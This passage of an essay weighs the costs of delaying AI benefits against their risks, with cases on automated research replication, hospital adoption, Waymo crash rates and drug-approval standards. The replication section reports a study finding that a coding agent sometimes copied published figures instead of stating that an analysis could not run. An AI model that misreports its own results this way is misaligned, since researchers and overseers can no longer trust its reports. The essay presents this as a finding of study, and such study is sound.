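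There are still reasons against release. Less skilled attackers would gain most, because they have almost no other way to get a similar model. Nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. One compromise is to give selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If defenders take six months on average to build their protection and get a year's head start, they have about a 64 percent chance of finishing before both the attackers and the public get the model.

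Each policy Commey considers is best for some combination of inputs, and how often each is best depends strongly on the range of values allowed. The relative speed of attackers and defenders determines which of them withholding delays, but the best policy also depends on the harm from casual misuse and the size of the benefits. Unlike the chance of extinction, some of these quantities can be measured.

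### Which results depend on the inputs

Several conclusions hold when the assumptions change. If extra income soon stops adding much to welfare, faster growth can't justify a large risk of extinction. Jones finds this, as do Growiec and Prettner, although their limits on acceptable risk differ by a factor of thousands. Longer lives can justify a much larger risk than higher incomes can, in both Jones's model and Bostrom's. Bostrom's is the only 2026 model that includes longer lives as a separate benefit, so the others probably understate how much delay would harm people who are ill or old.

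The models agree that waiting is worthwhile only while it reduces the danger faster than its costs build up, but they disagree about what those costs are. Companies and states with something to gain from being first will also tend to accept more risk than a planner who acts for everyone. Many of the models share the same basic structure, and Gan explicitly builds on Binder and Bostrom, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

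The acceptable level of risk is much less reliable. In Jones's first model, it falls from 33 to 4 percent when *γ* rises from 1 to 2, and to zero when the yearly danger doubles. In his second, it rises from 4.9 to 29 percent if AI halves the death rate. Binder's 38-year wait becomes 9.4 years if the model counts ordinary deaths. None of these models estimates the chance of catastrophe. Jones made up his yearly figures, Gan took 75 percent from a scenario, and Roussel and colleagues based their 15 percent on surveys of experts.

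## Whether the benefits need deliberate effort

Longer lives may be worth a large risk, but how best to spend the next $100 million also depends on whether deliberate effort would bring the cures sooner. If they will arrive on the same day without any special effort, the money would do more good elsewhere, however valuable the cures are.

People who compare causes often look at three things. *Scale* is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. *Tractability* is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve, and it is the weak point of MacAskill's case for improving the far future. *Neglectedness* is how little people already spend on the problem. An extra $1 million raises spending by 1 percent in a field that gets $100 million a year, but by only 0.001 percent in a field that gets $100 billion.

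Scale is the easiest of the three to defend. *Preparing for Launch* (2025), an essay by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US science and technology policy think tank, cites a list of medical technologies by Jacob Trefethen, a global health grantmaker. The list includes vaccines for malaria and an adult vaccine for tuberculosis. Together, the technologies would prevent about 3.6 million deaths a year, or 6 percent of all deaths. Trefethen thinks scientists could develop all of them, but probably not within five years. Reaching that total would require the people who need these technologies to get them, and AI would deserve credit only for the time it saved.

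If $100 million of well-chosen work brought the whole list forward by a month, it would save 300,000 lives. According to IFP, the world spends roughly that much each year on technical research into AI misuse and misalignment, so the same money could double that research for a year. With 8 billion people alive, the safety research would save more existing lives if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 27,000. Counting future generations as well would make that threshold far lower. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, so the choice depends mostly on how neglected and tractable each kind of work is.

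### Markets already pay for useful AI

A company that cures a common cancer will become very rich, so investors and scientists need no encouragement to try. Preventing a catastrophe pays much less, because most of the people it would save are not the company's customers. This is a reason for anyone with time or money to give to work on the risks and leave the benefits to the market.

Dario Amodei gave a version of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024 to explain why he and Anthropic had mostly discussed risks. He wrote that market forces drive the development of AI and make many of its benefits seem inevitable, unless the risks "derail everything." The risks are not predetermined, so people can do more to change them. His three other reasons were that companies that praise their own products sound like propagandists, leaders who talk as if they will save the world sound like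 prophets, and talk of uploaded minds and space travel puts most people off. Those three are reasons to be careful about how one describes the benefits, but only the argument about market forces bears on whether extra effort would bring the benefits about.

The history of AI gives the argument some support. IFP points out that Google worked on language to improve search and sell more advertising, and that this work led to the design behind nearly all of today's leading models. The chips that train those models descend from chips made for video games. Twenty years ago, someone who wanted to speed up medical progress probably wouldn't have thought of subsidising video games.

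Deliberate effort can also come too early. IFP gives the example of mathematically proving that the software running power grids and other critical systems is secure. This would be extremely expensive today, but it could suddenly become affordable as AI gets better at programming. Until then, it makes more sense to track AI's abilities and prepare governments to buy the new software quickly.

Even an inevitable benefit can be delayed. Even if the technologies on Trefethen's list are certain to arrive eventually, each year of delay means up to 3.6 million more deaths. Amodei also wrote that *many* benefits seem inevitable, and added "not all" in brackets.

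### What markets leave out

IFP's reply focuses on those exceptions. Some benefits may come late or never because they are public goods, which many people can enjoy without paying, or because the research is risky and needs a lot of money upfront. The reply's examples include treatments that nobody can patent, basic neuroscience and the automated replication of scientific studies.

Suppose an AI system finds that a cheap old drug probably slows Alzheimer's disease. A trial would cost $50 million, and if it succeeded, the drug would be worth billions of dollars to patients. But any manufacturer could then sell the drug for a few cents a pill, so the company that paid for the trial would never get its money back. A better AI system might make the discovery sooner, but it would not give anyone a reason to run the trial.

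IFP complains that Amodei's essay offers an attractive vision without saying how to bring about the benefits that markets neglect. The complaint is mostly fair, but IFP and Amodei disagree less than it suggests. Amodei calls rapid growth in poor countries a dream scenario that won't happen by default, and says spreading new treatments there will take a huge effort from governments and charities.

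Much of the dispute about neglectedness comes from measuring it for AI as a whole. Companies spend so much on AI that another $10 million from a donor for "AI progress" would achieve almost nothing. The same $10 million might double the budget for a particular vaccine or dataset. That wouldn't necessarily be better than funding safety research, which is also small by IFP's own figures, and it would help only if more money could advance the work.

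IFP cites two past successes as evidence of tractability. In the 1980s, the United States began to speed up gene sequencing through the Human Genome Project, which put its results in the public domain and helped prevent broad patents on raw genetic sequences. During the pandemic, Operation Warp Speed combined government purchases with faster regulation, and companies developed a COVID vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. Two successes can't show how often such programmes work, and few diseases will get as much money and attention as COVID did.

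### Automating the replication of science

In *The Replication Engine*, IFP's detailed plan for one of its examples, Abel Brodeur and Bruno Barbarioli propose a system that would check every quantitative paper when its author submits it to a journal. One AI agent would extract the paper's results. A second would run the author's code to see whether it produces them, a third would look for coding errors and odd data, and a fourth would test whether the main results hold under reasonable changes to the analysis. The system would give each part of the analysis a green, amber or red badge, and readers would see the outcome if the journal published the paper.

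People can do this work by hand, but very slowly. *PaperRepro* (2026), which presents another automated checker, notes that it took 347 researchers to reproduce 110 social science papers. Brodeur and Barbarioli want the US National Science Foundation to fund a three-year pilot that would check 15,000 papers for $10 million, or about $670 each. They think publishers won't build the system on their own because the benefits would go to the whole research community. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that supports Brodeur's Institute for Replication, likewise says that companies lack the incentive to make academic research reliable.

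The plan would deliver less than its name suggests. The proposed system would *reproduce* studies by rerunning the original analysis on the original data, but *replicating* a study usually means collecting new data to see whether the finding holds. The largest loss the essay cites, $28 billion, comes from unreliable preclinical research, which includes experiments on cells and animals. Rerunning the analysis can't show whether those experiments would give the same results if repeated.

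Much of the technology has arrived since IFP published the plan. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied an AI workflow to 4,452 articles from five leading economics journals, nearly a third of the number in the proposed pilot. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78 percent) of the articles or their appendices, though a discrepancy may be trivial. The workflow also tested how much the results of 1,908 articles depended on small amounts of data. In 963 of them, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100 percent.

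Developers also have their own reasons to automate replication, because it is good practice for AI systems meant to do research. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes Faraday, a fairly small model that learned to replicate papers and outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers it had not trained on. Some of the benefit doesn't need AI. *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (Lakens, 2026) describes a free tool that uses ordinary code to find missing files, broken file paths and other common mistakes.

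Schwartz and colleagues could check so many articles only because economics journals have for years required authors to publish their data and code. That requirement took deliberate effort, and no AI company could have replaced it by building a better model. So although the technology came without the shared system that IFP wanted, this case supports Amodei's side less than it first appears to.

Official support has been harder to get than the software. In September 2026, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a five-year, $174 million programme to strengthen replication and reproducibility. Reason's *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check anything* (2026) reports that none of the money is reserved for replicating published findings. NIH staff had proposed three to five centres to redo selected studies, but an advisory council made up largely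 of NIH-funded researchers objected. Its members worried that a small group would choose the studies and that the centres would discourage innovative work. A replication done by hand costs about $50,000, so the budget could have paid for roughly 3,500 of them.

Reason treats the council's objections as self-interest, which is probably part of the explanation. There is also a serious case against spending much on replication. Good Science Project's *New Article in Harvard Data Science Review* recounts a conversation with an NIH official who thought exact replications teach scientists little and that it was better to fund new work extending a finding to other settings.

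Automated checkers also have weaknesses. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two coding agents the data and code from 54 papers. The better agent, Claude Code, got 93 percent of the individual tasks right and reproduced 78 percent of the papers completely. It also identified all ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. When it could also read the original paper, its score on those ten fell to 63 percent, because it tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that the analysis couldn't run. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the same problem could affect the system that Brodeur and Barbarioli propose, which also starts by reading the paper.

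Adding a human expert may not solve this. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that people who checked studies with AI help had no measurable advantage over those without it, and caught fewer major errors. General-purpose models working alone reproduced 37 percent of the results. Coding agents have improved since, but a journal that gives out green badges too easily could leave readers worse informed than if it gave none.

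The replication case suggests that deliberate effort matters less for building the AI than for creating the rules and institutions around it. A public programme to write the software in 2025 might have produced something that researchers could soon get elsewhere, whereas a rule that authors must share their code would have become more valuable with every new model.

### What holds a benefit back once the AI exists

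Amodei's essay explains why other benefits may follow the same pattern. He suggests thinking about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, or how much being smarter helps with a given task. An air force with no spare planes gains nothing from training more pilots. Similarly, a brilliant AI system may have to wait for cells to grow, for data that nobody has collected, or for people to change a law.

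Clinical trials are the clearest example. Amodei thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge trials to detect any effect. Under the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to show that a drug raises survival from 50 to 55 percent, but only about 17 to show a rise from 50 to 90 percent. If AI designs much better drugs, trials could become much smaller, and Amodei guesses that a drug might take about a year from start to finish.

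This is a good answer to the claim that trials must cancel out most of AI's speed, but small trials often miss rare dangers. A trial that gives a drug to 17 people has an 84 percent chance of missing a side effect that kills one person in a hundred. Treatments for ageing are also hard to test quickly, as Amodei recognises, because ageing takes decades. Researchers would need a reliable early sign that a treatment was working.

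Lack of access to data can be just as limiting. IFP says poor incentives and outdated government computer systems keep many useful scientific datasets from being used to train AI. It also blames regulation, predicting that conservation groups will delay clean energy projects and that the US drug regulator will stall new medicines for years. IFP calls the regulator's process "needlessly onerous", though some of that time goes to checking whether drugs are safe.

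People may also refuse a technology that works. Amodei worries about this but expects it to fade, because most people eventually adopt technologies they can choose for themselves. He thinks the lasting failures tend to be collective decisions, such as those that held back nuclear power. If he is right, mistrust is a bigger threat to a national system of shared medical records than to a new pill.

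Even people who want a treatment may be unable to pay for it. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits from powerful AI could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. Some technologies are easier to deliver there. For example, a single-dose malaria vaccine needs far fewer clinics and nurses than a drug that patients must take every time they fall ill.

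### Underuse in hospitals

Researchers have studied these barriers most closely in health care. Pagallo, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *The underuse of AI in the health sector*, reviewed why hospitals don't use AI tools that already exist. Some hospitals can't easily buy them. The software needs new hardware, maintenance and trained staff, and France's public purchasing rules may discourage hospitals there from buying expensive systems. In a 2019 survey of French university hospitals, 81 percent called AI a very important subject, but 24 percent said it wasn't really a priority for them.

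In other hospitals, doctors are reluctant because they fear legal trouble if a system harms a patient, can't explain its results, or find that it doesn't fit the way they work. The obstacles also depend on the tool. Software that advises on treatment needs access to patient records, which hospitals often keep in incompatible formats. Systems that monitor patients at home may fail because nobody has agreed to pay for them.

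Pagallo estimates that underuse costs Italy 1 to 2 percent of its GDP. Italy spends about 9 percent of GDP on public health care, so the loss would equal 11 to 22 percent of that budget. But the estimate also includes non-medical costs from the traffic and pollution caused by patients' unnecessary journeys.

Some of the reluctance to use AI that Pagallo and colleagues describe is reasonable, but they take it for granted that underuse exists and ask only how much is lost to it. They warn that small changes in the input can make the most powerful models give completely different answers, which could be fatal in medicine. They also mention a team that tracked how often doctors followed an alert system's advice. More doctors adopted the system after the team used their feedback to reduce the number of alerts, so the earlier low use was partly due to problems with the tool itself.

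The review's main success story is CURATE.AI, a system for choosing combinations of drugs, which moved quickly from a university in Singapore to the university's hospital in 2020. Its developers involved the medical regulator from the beginning, which seems to have saved time without weakening the checks. However, the medical result in the review is a good outcome for only one cancer patient.

More recent evidence comes from England, where the National Health Service (NHS) started a £21 million programme in 2023 to bring AI for diagnosing chest conditions to 66 hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. The programme had money and political support, but Digital Health's *It’s harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* reports that contracting took four to ten months longer than planned, with difficulties over governance, data collection and staff training. Eighteen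 months after contracting should have been complete, 23 of the trusts still weren't using the tools, according to *A third of hospital trusts not yet using AI tools* (Tanner, 2025).

Not every month of that delay was necessarily a loss to patients. In LungIMPACT, a large randomised trial in five NHS trusts, AI flagged abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could look at them first. UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports that patients with lung cancer did not get a diagnosis significantly sooner. The trial changed only the order in which radiologists read the scans. Patients probably lost little if their hospital was slow to adopt AI for this purpose, though the same software might help more if hospitals also sped up the appointments and tests that follow the X-ray.

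### Three ways to respond

Someone who wants to reduce missed benefits could try to speed up all AI development, advance a few chosen uses, or remove barriers to tools that already exist.

Speeding up everything has the advantage of bringing forward benefits nobody has thought of yet. But it is the least neglected option, and it does little about the other causes of delay. Suppose a drug takes one year to design and nine years to test and approve. AI that halves the design time saves six months, while halving the time for testing and approval saves four and a half years. Amodei expects AI to find ways around such obstacles eventually, for instance by predicting drugs' effects so well that trials need fewer attempts. That would strengthen the case for speeding up everything in the long run.

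This response also conflicts most directly with safety, because it brings forward dangerous abilities along with useful ones and leaves less time to prepare for the dangerous ones. Anyone who favours it has to accept the trade-offs in Bostrom's and Jones's models.

Advancing chosen uses is closer to what Ord calls differential progress. IFP thinks earlier versions of that idea focused too much on risks and too little on diseases that already kill millions of people. Building a database to help AI find new antibiotics, or paying for trials of drugs that nobody can patent, hardly affects how soon anyone builds superintelligence. Some projects, such as vaccines that scientists can quickly adapt to a new virus, also make the world safer.

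A project with a beneficial purpose can still be dangerous. AI that speeds up medical research could also help someone design a biological weapon, so IFP wants companies that sell custom DNA to screen their orders and customers. Work on automated replication could contribute to the race to build more capable AI. Hughes presents Faraday as a step towards agents that can carry out long scientific projects by themselves, and such agents could also speed up AI research.

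Removing barriers to existing tools creates the least conflict with a pause, because a government could stop companies from training more powerful models and still help hospitals use existing ones. Whether it conflicts with safety in other ways depends on the barrier. A ten-month delay in a hospital's purchasing department doesn't make anyone safer, and neither do computers that can't exchange records. But liability rules and safety tests keep bad tools away from patients, even though they also delay some good ones. A regulator can often make a test faster without making it easier to pass, by hiring more staff or by advising developers early, as in Singapore.

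Careful deployment may increase the total benefit. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that countries and companies should maximise the benefits of AI minus the costs of accidents and misuse. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI immediately and gains $10 billion a year but loses $4 billion a year to accidents. Another spends two years preparing, then gains the same amount each year but loses only $1 billion. The second country's total net gain catches up after six years, including the two spent preparing, and stays ahead unless the first country learns to prevent its accidents. If accidents are rare or cheap, waiting two years would be a mistake. Jackson describes several possible futures but doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

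### Whose interests the argument serves

AI companies gain if voters and politicians worry about missed benefits, because people who fear losing a cure are less likely to support strict regulation. Amodei recognized this problem in 2024, when he wrote that spending too much time "talking your book" (finance slang for promoting investments you already own) was bad for the soul.

Talk of risk can be good for business too. In January 2026, Amodei returned to the dangers in a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic's safety measures also make its models more reliable, which business customers want, so the essay worked as marketing as well as a warning. The magazine added that this didn't make him insincere. If a commercial motive refuted a claim, we would have to reject what AI companies say about the dangers of their products as well as the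 benefits.

A speaker's motive matters most when their word is our only evidence. Suppose we think a new system has an even chance of saving many lives. The company that makes it would say it will save many lives 95 percent of the time if that were true and 90 percent of the time if it were false, so hearing the claim raises our estimate only to about 51 percent. An independent expert who would say so 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent if it were false would raise our estimate to 80 percent. The company's motive makes its claim very weak evidence, but it doesn't make the claim less likely to be true. If the company publishes a well-run trial, readers can judge the trial instead.

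Motives can still distort a debate even when every statement in it is true. A company has good reason to publicise the cures that regulation might delay and no reason to mention the ones it has decided not to pursue. Its critics also select their examples, as do people who have nothing to sell. The researchers who advised the NIH against replication centres had their own work to protect. Brodeur runs the kind of institute that could win the contract he proposes. Schwartz worked as a contractor for Anthropic on the economics study, whose results reflect well on AI. These interests are a good reason to check everyone's figures, though they don't show that anyone is wrong.

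The charge of commercial interest also applies to some responses more than others. AI companies would gain a great deal from a policy of speeding up everything, and something from hospitals buying more software. They would gain very little from the benefits that most need deliberate effort, such as a trial of an unpatentable drug or a tuberculosis vaccine for people who can't pay much for it, so they have little reason to talk about them.

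## How to estimate a benefit that did not happen

If nobody runs a trial of a cheap old drug for Alzheimer's disease, no hospital will have a list of the patients it would have helped. An accident involving AI usually has a victim and a date, and often an investigation, but a missed benefit has none of these. Estimating its size means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed.

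Part of this difficulty arises even when people do get a treatment. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients survive without a drug, and 550 of another 1,000 survive with it. The drug saves a net 50 people per thousand, but nobody can tell whom it saved. The results fit a drug that saved 50 people and killed none, but also one that saved 150 and killed 100. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, trace the problem to our seeing only one of each person's possible outcomes. The average effect is enough for most policy purposes, but for a drug that never came out, even the average is a guess because there is no treated group.

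### The basic calculation

A simple formula sets out what has to be guessed:

lost benefit = people affected per year × gain per person × years of delay × probability that the delay caused the loss.

Suppose 6,000 people a year develop a fatal disease, and a new drug would give each of them five more years of life. A pause in AI development delays the drug by eighteen months, and there is a 60 percent chance that it would have come out on time without the pause. The expected loss is 6,000 × 5 × 1.5 × 0.6, or 27,000 years of life.

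The harms of the faster path must then be subtracted from this total. If there is a 10 percent chance that tests during the pause will reveal a flaw that would have shortened the lives of the 9,000 early patients by two years each, the pause saves an expected 1,800 years of life, which leaves a net loss of 25,200 years.

All four factors are uncertain. The number of people affected includes only those who would have received the drug. If only a third of patients could get it, the loss before subtracting harms falls from 27,000 years to 9,000. The gain per person depends on the best treatment they would have had anyway. The delay to patients may be shorter than the pause, because other work can continue in the meantime.

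The probability is the hardest part to estimate, partly because causes of delay overlap. In the ALS case, the pause made patients wait eighteen months longer if the regulator was ready for the drug, but only six months longer if it had a backlog. If there is a 40 percent chance of such a backlog, the pause adds an average of 13.2 months (0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 6). The formula gives only 10.8 months because it counts either the full eighteen-month delay or none at all.

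Errors in the factors also multiply. If the true number of patients, gain per patient and length of delay could each be half or double the estimate, the loss could be from about 3,400 to 216,000 years of life. Unrelated errors tend to partly cancel out, which would narrow the likely range to roughly 8,000 to 90,000.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are an easier case, because people already drive on the same streets and the police record many of their crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, and estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 in the same places. By that estimate, Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer in total.

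Suppose that Waymo could have doubled its service for one year, in the same areas and on similar streets, but a regulator made it wait. Earlier in its expansion, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so doubling that would have added about 208 million miles. At 3.10 fewer injury crashes per million miles, the added service would have prevented about 645 injury crashes. If each crash hurts 1.3 people on average, roughly 840 fewer people would have been hurt. If there was only an even chance that Waymo had enough cars to expand, both estimates halve.

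The estimate depends on where the expansion would have happened. Based on Waymo's figures, the extra miles would avoid about 1,260 injury crashes if they were all driven in San Francisco, but only about 290 if they were all driven in Phoenix, where human drivers crash much less often per mile.

The choice of comparison group matters at least as much. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 81 percent fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, almost the same reduction as Waymo found. But their rates were 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for people, a difference of only 1.21. On these figures, the year's delay means about 250 additional injury crashes instead of 645.

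The two human rates differ partly because Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive most. Both choices are reasonable. Teoh and colleagues use averages for whole urban areas and do not correct for unreported crashes. They found that Waymo's rate for crashes of all severities was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 3 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes. The researchers assessed the crashes themselves but relied on Waymo for the mileage and for the crash reports, which federal rules require the company to file.

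Both human rates include drunk and distracted drivers. They are the right comparison if Waymo replaces average traffic, but the drivers it replaces may be professionals who crash less. If those drivers have a third fewer injury crashes than average, the delay results in about 380 additional crashes, based on Waymo's figures.

The estimate also assumes that each extra Waymo mile replaces a mile that somebody would have driven. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, but only 32.3 million of them with passengers. At that ratio, a commuter who takes a robotaxi instead of driving avoids one human-driven mile for roughly every 1.9 miles the robotaxi drives. Other passengers would have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home. The table shows how much this matters. It treats those alternatives as free of crashes,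 which slightly understates Waymo's benefit.

| Assumptions about the extra 208 million miles | Injury crashes avoided in a year |
|---|---|
| Waymo's rates, and every mile replaces a human-driven mile | 645 |
| The same, but the drivers replaced crash a third less than average | 383 |
| Waymo's rates, and only miles with passengers replace human driving | 272 |
| The same, but 30 percent of passengers would not have gone by car | 149 |
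| Teoh and colleagues' rates, and every mile replaces a human-driven mile | 252 |
| Teoh and colleagues' rates, only miles with passengers count, and 30 percent would not have gone by car | 56 |

The answer changes more than tenfold, although the percentage reduction in crashes hardly changes. The lower figures underestimate the benefit where robotaxis replace ordinary taxis, which also drive empty some of the time. Still, converting a percentage reduction into a number of people requires knowing how those people would otherwise have travelled.

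Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent to cancel it, but that figure doesn't follow from its own rates. At those rates, if the extra traffic didn't make other drivers crash more, Waymo would have to drive about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced (3.77 ÷ 0.67) to cancel the benefit.

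Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because nobody inside can get hurt. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, nearly half of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81 percent damaged only property, compared with 55 percent when the car had passengers. The reduction in injuries is a real benefit, but some of it would disappear if the cars carried more people.

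We can't conclude much about deaths from any of this. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, so a difference of one or two crashes would change the comparison considerably. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to report a separate result for fatal crashes.

Scaling the estimate up to every car in the country would also overstate the benefit. Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes, and the average US crash involves 1.8 of them. For a small fleet surrounded by human drivers, each vehicle kept out of a crash is roughly one crash avoided. If driverless cars replaced all human-driven cars, the same calculation would count many crashes twice.

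### The freeway restrictions

Waymo's 82 percent figure comes only from surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles for a comparison. The lack of freeway data became important on 11 November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

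Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in a year, though it still gives more than half a million rides a week on other streets. The company says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, who cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its present cars may perform differently from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

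Any estimate of the benefit lost to the restrictions has to start with invented numbers. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles, and Waymo would have driven 2.5 million freeway miles during a three-month ban. If Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on freeways too, the ban would lead to about two more injury crashes. If Waymo crashed twice as often as human drivers, the ban would prevent 2.5. Either effect would be smaller because some riders will take a slower Waymo on surface streets instead of switching to a human driver.

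The lack of collisions so far doesn't show which case is right. As a rule of thumb, if an event hasn't happened in *n* million miles, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n* per million. After 5 million freeway miles without a serious injury, the rate could be as high as 0.6 per million miles, nearly three times Waymo's estimate for human drivers on surface streets. The DMV also had evidence of a specific fault, since the cars continued to enter construction zones after Waymo tried to fix the problem in the spring. It was reasonable to restrict freeway driving and leave the rest of the service running, because the evidence of a benefit is much better there.

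### Launching early or waiting

Before there was much evidence about driverless cars, the RAND report *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) used a model to estimate the harm from waiting for safer ones. It compared allowing sales once the cars were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and account for 80 percent of US driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People adopt these cars faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Launching early saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short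 run in most of them.

The result depends on cars improving faster when more of them are on the road. Waymo's record only partly supports this. Its cars passed the 75 percent mark for injury crashes after driving less than one ten-thousandth of the distance that Americans drive in a year, so it didn't need to sell millions of mediocre cars first, though it did need permission to use public roads. A small, supervised service seems to have provided much of the learning that mass sales provide in the model, at much less risk.

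Kalra also worried that one bad crash could lead to a backlash that halted the industry, and thought the best time to launch was probably somewhere between the two extremes. By a rough calculation from the scenarios, if a backlash would keep driverless cars off the road until 2070 and a late launch carried no such risk, launching early would save more lives on average as long as the chance of a backlash was below about 47 percent (1 − 580,000 ÷ 1,100,000).

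### Approving a bad drug or delaying a good one

Medicine has better evidence than either the freeway case or the RAND model. A randomised trial measures the gain per patient directly, and approval dates show how long people waited. But the trial is also one of the main reasons they wait, so getting a better estimate of the benefit means forgoing some of it.

A drug regulator can err by approving a bad drug or delaying a good one. Under the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 percent chance of passing its trial. If 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and trials are large enough to detect 80 percent of those, the regulator approves 80 good drugs and about 22 useless ones. If it instead lets useless drugs pass 25 percent of the time, it approves about 98 good drugs and 225 useless ones with trials of the same size. The looser standard adds about 18 good drugs and 200 useless ones,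 so it is better only if missing a good drug is at least 11 times as bad as approving a useless one.

The approval standard for new drugs may well be too strict for a disease that kills nearly everyone who has it. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used data on the burden of different diseases to calculate the best standard for each. The best standard for pancreatic cancer would approve an ineffective drug about 24 to 28 percent of the time. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the figure was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, which is stricter than the current rule. A single standard for all diseases therefore delays some drugs too long and approves others too easily.

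Other researchers have studied an actual change in the speed of drug review. In 1992, the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to fund faster reviews of their applications. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused a loss of at most 56,000 years.

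This is good evidence that faster FDA reviews were worthwhile, but the researchers did not count survivors. They estimated the gains to patients and companies in dollars, then converted them into years of life at about $100,000 per year. The gains came from hiring more reviewers, so we can infer little from them about what would happen if the FDA demanded less evidence.

### Errors that people notice

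A regulator who approves a dangerous drug will have to answer for it, but patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know it could have saved them. The same imbalance affects anyone who decides whether to use AI. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) shows how this imbalance can lead a sensible hospital to reject a tool that helps its patients.

In an example from Lehner and Yeo, clinicians use AI to read scans for cancer. For every 1,000 patients, the AI leads them to find 25 cancers they would otherwise have missed and to miss 10 they would otherwise have found. The patients are better off on balance, but a missed cancer often leads to an inquiry, while a correct diagnosis hardly ever does. Lehner and Yeo suppose that someone notices the AI's role in 80 percent of the misses it causes and 1 percent of the finds. For every 4,000 patients, the hospital would therefore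 learn, on average, of 32 cancers missed because of the AI and one found because of it.

They then score the results from the hospital's point of view. Without AI, the average score per patient is 0.18. With AI, it rises to 0.40 if only diagnostic accuracy counts. But each AI-caused miss that becomes known subtracts another 30 points for lawsuits and blame, while each AI-caused find that becomes known adds only 5. With these and smaller effects included, the score with AI is 0.15, so the hospital does better without it.

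All these numbers are illustrative, and a small change in them can reverse the conclusion. If the penalty for a noticed miss were 26 points instead of 30, the hospital would do better with the AI. The example shows that a hospital can rationally forgo a benefit to its patients, but not how often this happens.

Lehner and Yeo's real example is Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. According to a September 2023 report, its cars in San Francisco had caused 94 percent fewer accidents than human drivers doing similar work. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California withdrew the company's licence, General Motors took the cars off the road everywhere, and about a year later it gave up on driverless taxis.

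Lehner and Yeo think one freak accident outweighed a large overall benefit. They are probably partly right, but the DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, and a regulator has good reason to stop a company whose reports it can't trust. California also left Waymo's surface-street service alone, which suggests that visible errors don't always outweigh the benefits.

Airbags stayed in use even though their harms were similarly easier to see than their benefits. Inflating airbags had killed about 320 people in the United States by the start of 2009, while frontal airbags saved an estimated 50,000 lives there between 1975 and 2017. Everyone killed can be identified, but few of the people saved can be sure that they would have died without an airbag.

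Changing how people use a tool can make the incentives fairer. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, clinicians accept the AI's cancer diagnosis when its confidence is high and read every other scan themselves, so the AI never classifies a sick patient as healthy. The hospital avoids nearly all the blame, and patients gain 61 percent more than they would from the AI working alone.

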